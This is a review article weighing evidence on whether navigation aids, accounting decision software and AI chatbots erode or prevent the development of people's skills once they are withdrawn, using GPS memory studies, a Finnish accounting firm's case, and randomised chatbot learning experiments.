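The quizzes may have helped partly because they gave people practice at something very close to the final test. Everyone returned to the same building, so the experiment can't show whether they would also have done better in a new one. Waters and Winter point out that nobody measured how much attention the extra work took. A driver working out a quiz answer may be slower to notice a hazard.

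Waters and Winter propose judging navigation aids by how quickly people can do without them. They cite a study of novice taxi drivers in Spain, most of whom became essentially independent of their devices after a learning period. But taxi drivers navigate all day, often through the same streets, so people who drive less may take much longer to become independent, or never do so.

### Heavy and light users in an unfamiliar place

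To find out whether GPS weakens people's general ability to navigate, researchers have to test them somewhere GPS has never guided them. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) reports such a test. The researchers asked 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, about their GPS use and estimated each driver's lifetime hours of use. The drivers then explored two virtual mazes without GPS.

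In one maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform, with landmarks such as mountains and pyramids in the distance. People saw the paths two at a time and had to learn which of each pair hid an object. They could remember where the path lay in relation to the landmarks, or learn a rule such as "when I see the pyramids, go left".

The researchers then paired each path with a different neighbour. People who followed the rule now went the wrong way, but those who had learned where the paths were could still find the objects. In the other maze, people also drew a map from memory and described how they had found their way.

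People who had used GPS more over their lifetimes tended to do worse on five of 11 measures. For example, they noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps. But they learned both mazes about as quickly as lighter users. The five correlations ranged from −0.20 to −0.26, so lifetime use accounted for only about 4% to 7% of the variation between people on each of those measures.

Even these small correlations are uncertain. Dahmani and Bohbot used one-sided intervals, which make it easier for a result in the expected direction to count as significant. By the usual two-sided test, a correlation among 50 people has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, and none of the five does. Chance alone would rarely produce five such results out of 11 if the measures were unrelated, but they overlap, since someone who notices few landmarks will probably draw a poor map too.

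An effect this small might never matter to a driver in Montreal, but it could matter more to Inuit hunters. Waters and Winter explain that the hunters took up GPS because it saves time and makes travel in fog less risky. However, the most direct route on the screen may not be safe, and Dahmani and Bohbot warn that relying too heavily on GPS can be life-threatening if it breaks down. The US Navy has resumed teaching navigation by the stars for a similar reason.

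Miola and colleagues combined results from 18 studies:

| What the studies measured | Correlation with GPS use (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of an area | −0.18 (−0.28 to −0.08) |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 (−0.39 to −0.12) |
| Wayfinding, mostly with GPS on | 0.07 (−0.28 to 0.41) |

The first figure combines experiments on single trips with studies that compared heavier and lighter users. The experiments had mixed results, while all five user comparisons found that heavier users knew less. The more consistent results therefore come from the user comparisons, which are weaker evidence of cause. The wayfinding figure mostly describes how people perform with GPS, and Miola and colleagues note a lack of evidence on how people find their way without it. They also judged 69% of the studies they reviewed to have a moderate or high risk of bias.

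### Do poor navigators simply use GPS more?

People who get lost easily may use GPS more than others do, so heavy users could navigate worse on average even if GPS has no effect on anyone's ability. This problem, called reverse causation, can arise in any comparison between people who chose how much to use an aid.

Dahmani and Bohbot asked the drivers to rate their own sense of direction. The ratings were unrelated to lifetime GPS use, with a correlation of 0.07, so the researchers concluded that the heavier users had not turned to GPS to make up for a poor sense of direction.

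That conclusion depends on people knowing how well they navigate, and these drivers didn't seem to. Their self-ratings were unrelated to their results in one maze. In the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse on one of the later tests. A driver could have always navigated poorly, and used GPS more as a result, without giving a low self-rating. In most of the other studies that Miola and colleagues reviewed, heavier GPS users did rate their sense of direction lower, as we would expect if poor navigators rely on it more.

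Measures of how dependent people feel on GPS have another problem. Dahmani and Bohbot's dependence scale includes the statement that the respondent gets lost easily in a new place without GPS. Poor navigators will tend to agree with it, so a link between dependence and poor navigation is partly built into the questionnaire.

GPS use may be more closely related to people's confidence in their navigation than to their ability. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (2025) reports that healthy older people who depended more on GPS rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective tests of navigation. One explanation it offers is that they developed their skills before GPS became common. If so, the result is mildly reassuring about whether GPS erodes existing skills, but it can't rule out that people who have had GPS since they began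 to drive never develop those skills.

Both explanations could be true. Miola and colleagues suggest that weaker navigators use GPS more and so lose more of their ability. A single round of testing can't distinguish that cycle from either cause alone.

### Thirteen people three years later

Dahmani and Bohbot invited all 50 drivers back for more tests after about three years. They had not originally planned a follow-up, and many drivers had moved away or could not be reached, so only 13 returned.

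Participants who had used GPS for more hours since they were first tested tended to decline more or improve less. The correlation was −0.68 for one of the tests in the 12-path maze (interval −0.91 to −0.10) and −0.52 for drawing a map (−0.79 to −0.21). But it was 0.05 (−0.60 to 0.60) for the first test after the paths were re-paired, although results on that test had been linked to lifetime GPS use among the original 50 participants.

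Dahmani and Bohbot compared 11 measures of navigation with two measures of GPS use, giving 22 correlations. Seven were significant by their one-sided intervals. With so few people, a correlation has to be about 0.6 to pass the usual two-sided test, and four of the seven were that large. Chance would produce about one correlation that large, so the pattern may well reflect a real relationship, though the measures overlap.

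The size of the effect is much less certain. When only very large correlations can reach significance, those that do are likely to be exaggerated. If the true correlation is closer to the −0.2 found among the original 50 drivers, a study would need about 190 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Dahmani and Bohbot themselves caution against strong conclusions.

The correlations also don't show that anyone got worse. The same pattern would appear if the lighter users had improved on their second visit and the heavier users had not changed. All 13 had used GPS in the meantime, so there was no comparison group without it.

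Reverse causation is also possible, since people whose navigation was getting worse may have started using GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot checked whether heavier GPS use was correlated with a decline in self-rated sense of direction and found no significant link. But the interval for that correlation ran from −0.92 to 0.98, so a strong correlation in either direction remains possible.

Miola and colleagues found only one other study that had followed people over time. In this 2018 experiment, Fajnerová and colleagues had people use smart glasses with GPS for about three hours a week over three months. They found no significant effect on wayfinding or on judging directions, compared with people who had no aid. Reverse causation is less of a concern because the use of GPS was part of the experiment. But participants used the glasses for only about 40 hours in total, and Miola and colleagues rated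 the study's risk of bias as high.

Even so, few studies of any aid have followed people for as long as three years. The Japanese colonoscopy study did, but it compared rooms with and without the software. Dahmani and Bohbot estimated how much each person had used the aid and gave everyone the same unaided tests at the start and end, so they could check whether people who used it more declined more.

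A stronger study would recruit a few hundred drivers, test them all, and ask a randomly chosen half to leave GPS off for familiar trips over the next year or two. Frequent testing need not be expensive. *Spatial Cognition in the Field* (2026) describes a method in which, several times a day for two weeks, people point their phones towards where they think north is and the compass records the error.

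## What happens when accountants lose their decision software?

In 2015 a Finnish firm dropped a program that had handled a difficult part of its clients' accounts. Its accountants then left out a necessary step because some of them did not know the program had been doing it. The firm needed outside consultants to correct the figures, and about two years later it was still rebuilding the skill. Studies of auditors also suggest that those who work with more directive software do worse without it, but these studies compared firms that may also have differed in other ways.

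Accounting software provides something closer to advice than an autopilot or a polyp detector does. It proposes answers to questions of professional judgement, such as how the tax rules apply to an asset or whether a failing company should close. A person with legal responsibility then accepts or rejects the answer. The Finnish program also did the calculations and filled in the forms, so its users could lose practice at routine work as well as at judgement.

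### A program for work that accountants disliked

In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied the firm, which they call AccComp. It had nearly 1,000 employees, and one unit did the accounts of other companies. The program dealt with fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars, which a company keeps for years. Spreading an asset's cost over those years is called depreciation.

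In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the depreciation in its tax return. If a company charges €20,000 in its accounts and €15,000 for tax, the accountant has to keep track of the €5,000 difference. Untracked differences build up over the years and become hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn this work mainly by doing it.

AccComp's accountants did much of their fixed-asset accounting by hand until 2008, when the firm bought a program for it. The accountants entered an asset's price and a depreciation method, and the program calculated the depreciation, filled in the tax forms and suggested replies to questions the tax office might ask. Over time, they began to submit its reports without examining them. One accountant, called Mary in the study, copied and pasted its suggested replies.

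In 2015, managers replaced the program and the firm's main accounting system with a single new system that had no functions for fixed assets. The accountants had to go back to spreadsheets.

### The step that nobody took

Some months later, the tax agency and clients began to ask why AccComp's balance sheets did not match. Nobody had been recording the differences between the two kinds of depreciation, a task the old program had done automatically. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) quotes an accountant who said it took a year to notice.

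The same ignorance had affected the choice of the new system. Before the switch, the accountants had asked for certain features, but they could not name all the ones they would need. The firm left out what people called a luxury feature, which turned out to be the missing step.

The accountants also struggled to calculate and report depreciation by hand, and could not always explain their own figures. When the head of the unit asked where some numbers in a tax report came from, one accountant said they came from the program's report.

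The accountants' most serious gap was their failure to record the differences, but they might have managed it if someone had told them to. A withdrawal test that gave them a list of steps could therefore have missed this gap. A test that met Trattner's requirement that people notice unprompted when a check is needed would have revealed it.

Only part of the loss was deskilling. Sue, who had been at AccComp for 15 years, had once done the work by hand but had forgotten how. Her colleague Amy had never managed fixed assets before the program arrived, so her case is closer to never-skilling. The accountant responsible for keeping the others' knowledge up to date was unhappy with the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards. An organisation can therefore lose a skill even if nobody forgets it, because experts leave and newcomers never learn it.

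### Why the firm had not noticed

The program worked so well for seven years that nobody had a reason to check the accountants' skills. They accepted nearly everything it produced, so the quality of the tax reports depended almost entirely on the program. The tax office often queried the firm's reports before 2008 but rarely did afterwards. Sue later said there had been no danger, because the program worked.

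AccComp had taken some precautions. The expert user went to outside courses and then trained the others, and the program could show how it reached its figures. But the firm did not require the other accountants to attend the outside courses, and it never tested what they knew. Amy often stopped listening in the internal sessions, since the program would apply any new rules anyway. The accountants rarely looked at the program's explanations.

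Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe two vicious circles. In one, an accountant who relies on the program pays less attention to the task, stops keeping up with the rules and checks the output less. The accountant's skill fades, which makes the task harder to do by hand and the program more attractive. In the other, the program improves the firm's results, so managers see no need to enforce training, and the accountants pay still less attention.

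This account of what happened at AccComp is plausible, but the researchers built the model from interviews there and a general pattern in management theory, so the same interviews can't also be used to test it. Professional accountants who reviewed the model found it relevant to their work, which is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about another firm would be.

### Relearning the work

The accountants taught themselves from tax regulations and the old program's manual. They could still open old client records in the program, and they exported its forms to a spreadsheet to work out how it had reached its figures. They also solved practice cases together and wrote manuals for future staff. AccComp sent them on chamber of commerce courses and this time made attendance compulsory. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

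For the hardest cases, the firm hired consultants from the company that had made the program. The consultants traced the missing differences and produced correct tax reports, which saved AccComp from sanctions. At least one client had asked how it could trust the firm's figures.

Much of the cost of the recovery was staff time, though Rinta-Kahila and colleagues do not give a total. Sue, who had mostly done basic accounting before the switch, now spent most of her time on fixed assets. The accounting manager said that profit margins in outsourced accounting were thin and that this manual work used up much of them.

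The recovery also depended heavily on what remained of the old program and on its maker. If an AI supplier closed, a firm that had used its service might have no old records to study and no consultants to call. A large neural network would also be much harder to reconstruct in a spreadsheet than a set of tax rules.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues question whether the accountants' skill was worth keeping if the work is going to be automated anyway, and AccComp later tried to add some automation to the new system. But accountants in Finland can go to prison in extreme cases of misreporting, so they have good reason to understand what they submit. The accounting manager, who had disliked the decision to drop the program, also thought staff were now better at noticing wrong figures.

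### What the interviews can establish

The case shows that professionals can lose an important skill, or fail to acquire it, without their employer noticing for years, but it can't show how often this happens. The researchers discovered the problem by chance while studying automation in general at AccComp. They would have had much less to write about if the firm's accountants had coped well.

The evidence comes mainly from 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss. Nobody tested the accountants before, during or after their years with the program, so the size of the loss is unknown. The new system also gave them more work, which may have caused some of their difficulties, though it would not explain why they did not know that a step existed.

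Studies of other workplaces have had different results. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite one by Sayed, in which employees did not lose skills after their company adopted software to run its business processes. Another, by Orellana, found that employees knew less about the task but more about the software, which made up for the loss. Knowledge of the software would have been little use to AccComp's accountants once the program had gone. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest comparing firms that dropped a piece of software with similar firms that kept it.

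### Auditors and novices without their software

McCall, Arnold and Sutton (2008), in *Use of knowledge management systems*, compared two groups of novices, one that learned with a computer system that supplied relevant knowledge and one that used traditional materials. According to *Can Knowledge Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* (Arnold, Collier and colleagues, 2018), the group with the system did better while they had it, but significantly worse than the other group after the researchers took it away.

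Psychologists have found the same reversal between practice and later tests. The result is evidence about never-skilling, since the novices were still learning the material. An experiment with a single learning task can't show whether an experienced accountant would lose knowledge over several years.

Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, tested auditors who had used such software at work for much longer. They came from three international firms and had about six years' experience on average. Without their software, they listed the main business risks for clients in an industry they knew. Auditors whose usual software gave them less help with decisions listed more of the relevant risks.

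The software may have caused the difference, but the firms may also have recruited or trained people differently. Testing more auditors at the same three firms would not rule that out. Listing risks from memory is also only part of an auditor's job, and an auditor who lists fewer might still recognise the important ones in a client's files.

Arnold and colleagues describe a similar study by Stuart and Prawitt (2012), which compared auditors from two firms, one of which had more formal procedures and left less to individual judgement. The two groups did equally well on two simple tasks, but the auditors from the more formal firm did significantly worse on two complex ones. This study, too, is limited by having only two firms, but it suggests that a withdrawal test made up of easy cases could miss a real difference.

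Auditors may not notice what they have failed to learn. Dowling and Leech (2014), in *A big 4 firm's use of information technology*, interviewed auditors at a large firm that had introduced a new system. New auditors felt they knew far more than they would have without the system, while experienced ones found it restrictive.

### The theory of technology dominance

Much of this research tests a theory that the accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton published in 1998. They wanted to explain when professionals rely on software that gives expert advice, and how relying on it affects their decisions and skills. They define reliance as the degree to which people make the software's reasoning and results part of their own decision.

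Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022), in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, set out the original predictions:

| Situation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The user has low to moderate experience | The less experience, the more reliance |
| The task is complex | More reliance |
| The user is experienced and the task is complex | More reliance if the user knows the software well and its method resembles the user's own |
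| The user is less expert than the software | The less expert the user, the higher the risk of poor decisions |
| The user is as expert as the software | Relying on it improves decisions |
| The user keeps using it over time | Deskilling |
| A whole profession uses it for a long time | Knowledge in the field grows more slowly |

In this theory, "deskilling" includes never developing a skill in the first place. The predictions are most worrying for novices, who rely on the software most and are least able to tell when it is wrong.

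The predictions about reliance have held up fairly well. A 2005 experiment by Hampton tested them together and supported all but the one about knowing the software well, which it couldn't test because every participant said they knew it well. Sutton and colleagues report that a 2020 study by Williams, based on records of past decisions, supported all of them.

AccComp partly fits the theory. Even Sue relied heavily on the program for a complex task, as the theory predicts for experienced users. But the accountants trusted it because its results were right. They did not need its method to resemble their own, because they often did not know what its method was.

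The evidence is weaker for the theory's predictions about how reliance affects people. In McCall and colleagues' study, novices made better decisions with the system, although according to the theory they are the most at risk. Arnold and colleagues describe the research on this point as mixed.

Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) call the evidence for deskilling preliminary in *How Much Automation Is Too Much?*. Besides the studies by McCall and Dowling, they cite one in which people learned less when using automated tax software. They also cite research in which doctors seemed to become less confident in their own diagnoses, though doctors can lose confidence without losing skill.

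The deskilling prediction is too strong as a general rule, because customer-support agents kept part of their improvement when their AI assistant went down. The 2022 version of the theory adds conditions that make it more compatible with such cases. It predicts more deskilling when experts go long periods without practising and when the software hides how it reaches its advice. It also predicts that novices will learn more from software that shows them how the parts of a problem fit together.

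### Designing software that teaches

Arnold and colleagues had already tried out that last idea with 67 junior insolvency accountants in Australia. They spent three days on re-enacted cases, deciding whether companies in trouble should close, be sold or keep trading. For most cases, they had advice from an expert system, a program based on the reasoning of experienced practitioners.

The researchers varied the system in two ways. It arranged 25 pieces of information about the company either alphabetically or in a map showing how experts relate them to one another. It also displayed explanations either automatically or only when the user asked for them, as AccComp's program had.

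Before and after the training, the accountants arranged the same 25 items on a screen according to how closely they thought they were related. The researchers scored how similar each arrangement was to the experts', from 0 to 1:

| Version of the system | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical, explanations on request | 12 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Alphabetical, automatic explanations | 20 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
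| Expert map, explanations on request | 13 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Expert map, automatic explanations | 22 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The expert map made a statistically significant difference, but the automatic explanations did not by the usual standard. Arnold and colleagues give one-sided *p*-values of 0.01 for the map and 0.10 for the explanations, or about 0.03 and 0.20 in a two-sided test. Staff were not randomly assigned to groups, because each training session used one version of the system and the firms chose which session their staff attended.

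The map's effect may be partly due to memory. People who had seen the experts' arrangement on their screens for two days could reproduce some of it without understanding insolvency any better. On the last afternoon, the accountants also repeated two first-day cases without the system. Many said the cases were much easier, but they had already worked through them once.

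## When does AI help leave people better or worse afterwards?

After an AI chatbot is taken away, people who used it to get answers tend to do worse than people who did not use one, while those who used it to understand the problem tend to do as well or better. However, most of the evidence for this comes from observing how people chose to use a chatbot, and those who ask for explanations may already be keener to learn. Few experiments have randomly assigned different kinds of help.

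The choice matters more with a chatbot than with the Finnish accountants' program, which only produced the figures. A chatbot can write an answer, explain an idea or ask the user a question, so two people using the same chatbot can get very different amounts of practice.

### Losses after a quarter of an hour

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in all, including the one with the 17-point gap described earlier. Each took about 15 minutes. People in the AI groups practised with OpenAI's GPT-5, which the researchers removed without warning for the last three problems.

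| Task | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved by controls | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first gap is probably overestimated because of the uneven exclusions described earlier. The second fractions experiment and the reading experiment avoided that problem by basing exclusions on a pretest, and both gaps were still significant. Converted into percentage points, their 95% intervals are about 1 to 12 for fractions and about 3 to 22 for reading.

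The researchers also checked whether the remaining differences in dropout could explain the results. Among people who had solved all three pretest fractions, the gap was seven points. In the reading experiment, they removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group to make the groups equal in size, and an 11-point gap remained.

Other details may still have exaggerated the loss. In both fractions experiments, one of the three final problems was identical to a practice problem. The control group had worked on it minutes earlier, while many AI users had probably copied the answer, so part of the gap may reflect memory of that one problem. In the second experiment, the instructions encouraged only the control group to use pen and paper and to take their time. People who already had their working on paper were better prepared for the last three problems.

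Liu and colleagues suggest that getting answers in seconds changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone then feels like more effort. People who give up sooner may therefore have lost patience rather than skill. The increase in skipping fits this explanation, but it was not statistically significant in the second experiment.

### Four weeks of judging the news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed people for longer, testing 67 participants in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants first judged alone whether four news headlines and their pictures were real or fake. They then discussed these items with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and afterwards judged new items alone. The discussions raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points on average.

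On the new items, which people rated just after using the chatbot, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. On the items they rated before talking to the chatbot, it fell by 6.8 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, so there may have been no real change. If people had lost the ability to spot fakes, they should have lacked it at the start of the session too. The larger fall after using the chatbot suggests a temporary cause, such as tiredness or expecting help. But with so few people, the two falls may not really differ.

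Nearly all of the larger fall came from fake items, where accuracy dropped by about 13 points every two weeks. This probably wasn't just because people were calling more items real, since that should also have raised their accuracy on real items, which stayed about the same.

The study had no comparison group that judged news for four weeks without AI. People may have lost interest, or the later fakes may have been harder to spot, so it can't show that the chatbot caused the fall. Rani and colleagues recommend adding such a group.

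Participants' impressions were a poor guide to whether they had learned. About a quarter started out sceptical and came to feel that the AI was teaching them to spot fakes, although the group as a whole got no better at it.

### Experiments that found no loss

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from a fictional boss about a business problem. Participants had to work out what had gone wrong and write a reply. Some, chosen at random, had an assistant built on GPT-4.1. Afterwards, without AI, everyone had to explain the root cause of the problem and recall details of the case.

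People who had used the assistant did no worse on these questions than people who had not. Among people with less education, those who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 57th percentile.

However, the questions were about the case people had just worked on, so someone who had read the AI's diagnosis could repeat it without being able to diagnose another company's problem. Cruces and colleagues say they did not design the questions as a general test of skill. A second, unfamiliar case would have been a better test of that.

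The two randomised logic-puzzle experiments described earlier come closer to testing skill, because people had to solve whole new puzzles alone afterwards. In each puzzle, people put six objects in order by following clues. During practice, some could give up a fraction of a point to have an AI reveal where objects belonged. The experiments had different participants and varied different features of the help.

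In the first, Wu and colleagues varied how much the AI revealed. People whose AI revealed three positions at a time later did about as well as people who had no AI. Those whose AI revealed only one later placed fewer objects correctly per minute than people without AI, though chance could explain that difference (*p* = 0.08). If revealing part of the answer were harmful in itself, the AI that revealed more should have done more harm.

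The second experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* varied the price of help. All groups were about equally accurate on the final puzzles, but people who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had no AI. The cheap-help group's smaller gain in correct items per minute, reported earlier, therefore seems to come from working more slowly rather than making more mistakes.

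### Students who learned more with a chatbot

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a gain that lasted at least a week. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use AI, and about two-thirds of them did. All the students then took a test without AI. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, again without AI.

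Students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others on the first test and 5.1 points higher on the second. Both gains equal 0.27 SD. They are modest in practice, at about a third of a question on the first test, which had five questions, and half a question on the second, which had ten.

The AI group also broke the rules more often during the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could account for about a third of the first gain. Cheating is less likely to explain the second gain, because the later test had different questions.

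While students had AI, their essays were not clearly better than the other students'. A week later, when the AI group wrote without it, graders scored their essays 0.41 points out of ten higher for both style and relevance to the question. The gains in accuracy, evidence, organisation and overall quality were smaller and could be due to chance.

The AI may have produced the gains partly by freeing time for studying. Both groups spent about the same amount of time on the task, but the AI group spent less of it writing and more reading and searching. In ordinary coursework, students might stop early instead, and Contractor and Reyes warn that they could then learn less overall.

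Students who had not used AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the second test by 25 percentage points, about five times the actual effect. Those who had been allowed AI guessed just under four points, which was close.

### An open chatbot and a tutor

Contractor and Reyes let students use AI however they liked, whereas Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned the form of help in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics. Some used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others used a tutor version that gave teacher-prepared hints instead of answers, and a third group had no AI.

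The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48%, but when students later took an exam without it, their grades were 17% lower than those of students who had never had it. The tutor raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later loss, but it did not produce a comparable gain on the exam.

PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, a news report on the study, says that students copied the ordinary chatbot's answers, including wrong ones, without understanding them. Students with the tutor had to attempt the problems themselves.

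The experiment shows that the design of an AI can change what people retain, but not which part of the design made the difference. Besides withholding answers, the tutor had guidance from teachers and may have made fewer mistakes. Testing a third chatbot that had the same guidance but gave full answers on request would separate the effect of withholding answers from the effect of the guidance.

People can still learn when AI gives them full solutions. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people in which mathematics help written by ChatGPT, including worked solutions, led to learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people without help. Help written by human tutors led to smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

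Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 SD. The ordinary chatbot in the Turkish school was among the worst, with a loss of 0.19 SD. Teacher-guided classroom practice with a chatbot produced gains of 0.21 to 0.26 SD, and a tutor based on the course textbook produced a gain of 0.34 SD. The average is a poor guide to the effect of any one product because it combines ordinary chatbots with systems that researchers designed for teaching.

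### Who does the difficult part

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) watched screen recordings to see how people used an AI while learning. They asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

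The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points (the paper reports 17%). On average, they were not significantly faster, statistically, at finishing. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the developers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them.

Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

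| Use of the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

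The seven developers who asked the AI only about concepts wrote their own code and fixed their own errors. They scored about as well as the developers without AI, who averaged roughly 66%. Those who had the AI write the code and then questioned it did best, but there were only two.

The developers chose how to use the AI, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions and would have scored well anyway. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning people either an assistant that only explains or one that only writes code.

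Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger groups in their second fractions experiment. The 189 people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 82 who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%. These groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but they may have differed in motivation.

The contrast between the two kinds of use is less clear in Contractor and Reyes's experiment. They used students' chat records to identify those who worked with the AI, mostly by asking for explanations, and those who had it do the work. The table gives each group's difference from students without AI, in SD:

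| Outcome | Worked with the AI | Had the AI do the work |
|---|---|---|
| First test | +0.44 | +0.33 |
| Test a week later | +0.29 | +0.19 |
| First essay, overall quality | +0.05 | +0.54 |
| Essay a week later, overall quality | +0.22 | +0.02 |

Students who had the AI do the work wrote much better essays than students without AI, but on a test a week later the two groups differed by only 0.10 SD, which could easily be due to chance. The students who had handed over the work showed no sign of doing worse. They had still spent time on the topic, and the essay was only part of what they had to learn.

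Effort may matter more than how often people ask for help. In the logic-puzzle experiment that varied the price, people who spent a larger share of their time thinking before asking for help improved more. The number of requests made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for this effort and people's initial ability. Cruces and colleagues also found that heavy AI users did substantially better on the later questions only if they had put sustained effort into the task themselves.

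The trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI may have benefited in the same way, because they still had to judge each spot the software marked.

A style of conversation can be correlated with later success without causing it. In Rani and colleagues' data, people whose chatbot had asked them guiding questions were later better at spotting fake news alone (a correlation of 0.29). But guiding questions correlated more strongly (0.46) with how well people did *before* talking to the chatbot in each session, so people who were already good at the task may have been asked more of them.

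### Explanations without the answer

The timing of an AI's answer may matter as much as whether it gives one. Trattner describes three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina (2022) in which people judged the nutrients in meals. People learned when the AI explained the relevant facts without recommending an answer, and also when they answered first and then read a correct explanation.

People who made a first choice before seeing the AI's recommendation and explanation learned no more than if they had just been told whether they were right, possibly because the recommendation let them settle on a final answer without reading the explanation. Designers who want people to learn could have the AI explain the considerations but hold back its recommendation until the person has made a final decision.

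Other experiments suggest the content of the explanation matters too. Trattner cites one by Buçinca and colleagues (2025) in which explanations that contrasted the right answer with a likely misconception improved the decisions people later made without AI.

A difference in feedback may also explain part of the loss in the fractions experiments. Liu and colleagues showed people the correct solution whenever they gave a wrong answer. People who copied GPT-5's correct answers made few mistakes, so they saw these solutions less often than the control group did. In the logic-puzzle experiments, everyone saw the correct solution after every puzzle, and the losses were smaller or absent. The tasks differed in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

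Trattner proposes that people could learn less from an AI that is always right than from one they know makes mistakes. If they trust the AI's verdicts completely, they have no reason to examine the evidence, so they get no practice at it. The prediction applies when people later receive a correct explanation from another source. Trattner has simulated the theory's implications but has not yet tested the prediction on people.

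Errors alone don't help. The Turkish students copied the ordinary chatbot's mistakes. An error prompts people to check only if they suspect it, and beginners may not be able to tell that an answer is wrong. Deliberately making an AI adviser less accurate would also be a large sacrifice for the sake of practice. Occasional exercises in which people know that some answers are false could give them the same reason to check.

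### Go players after AlphaGo

Players of the board game Go study with AI and then compete without it. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and in early 2017 a similar program became freely available. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, describes earlier work by Choi and colleagues that measured the quality of Go players' individual moves. Move quality had been fairly stable, then improved by more than half a percentage point within a year and by two points in just under two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

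The chess study also describes work by Shin and colleagues, who compared Go players who had access to such a program with players in the Korean army who did not. Only those with access improved significantly, which makes it less likely that all players were getting better for some other reason. But the comparison was not randomized, and military service may have affected the players' training in other ways.

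Researchers disagree about what the players learned. Another study by Shin and colleagues found that as players' moves improved, they also became more novel. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that Shin and colleagues take this as evidence that the programs improved human reasoning and encouraged players to innovate. However, *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* points to a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same moves as a program like AlphaGo's successor, which would happen if players were copying the AI's moves and passing them on.

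Both could be true, since a move copied from an AI is new to human play. One way to find out would be to give players positions they could not have memorised from the AI. Chess offers some evidence that strong players can learn an idea rather than just a move. According to *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, grandmasters applied strategic concepts from a chess AI after seeing only a few examples.

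Even if Go players mostly copy AI moves, they have to remember and choose them on their own during a game. This gives them regular unaided practice, which people don't get if they consult an AI about every decision. Go players also find out in each game how well their moves worked. The Go results fit the guidance experiments on physical skills, which suggested that help after an attempt is less likely to cause dependence than help during it.

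### Beginners and stronger learners

It is unclear whether beginners or stronger learners keep more of what they gain with AI. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students in the lowest quarter by college grades gained 0.05 SD on tests, while those in the upper three-quarters gained 0.19 to 0.29 SD. Wu and colleagues found a similar split with the AI that revealed three positions. People who had started above the median later placed 5.2 objects correctly per minute, while those who had started below it placed 2.6. The gap was smaller among people without AI, at 4.8 compared with 3.4.

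In that experiment, stronger learners tended to ask for the AI's help later and more selectively, perhaps because they knew enough to see which part of a problem they needed help with. The patent lawyers described earlier fit this pattern, since the senior ones kept most of the advantage after AI was withdrawn.

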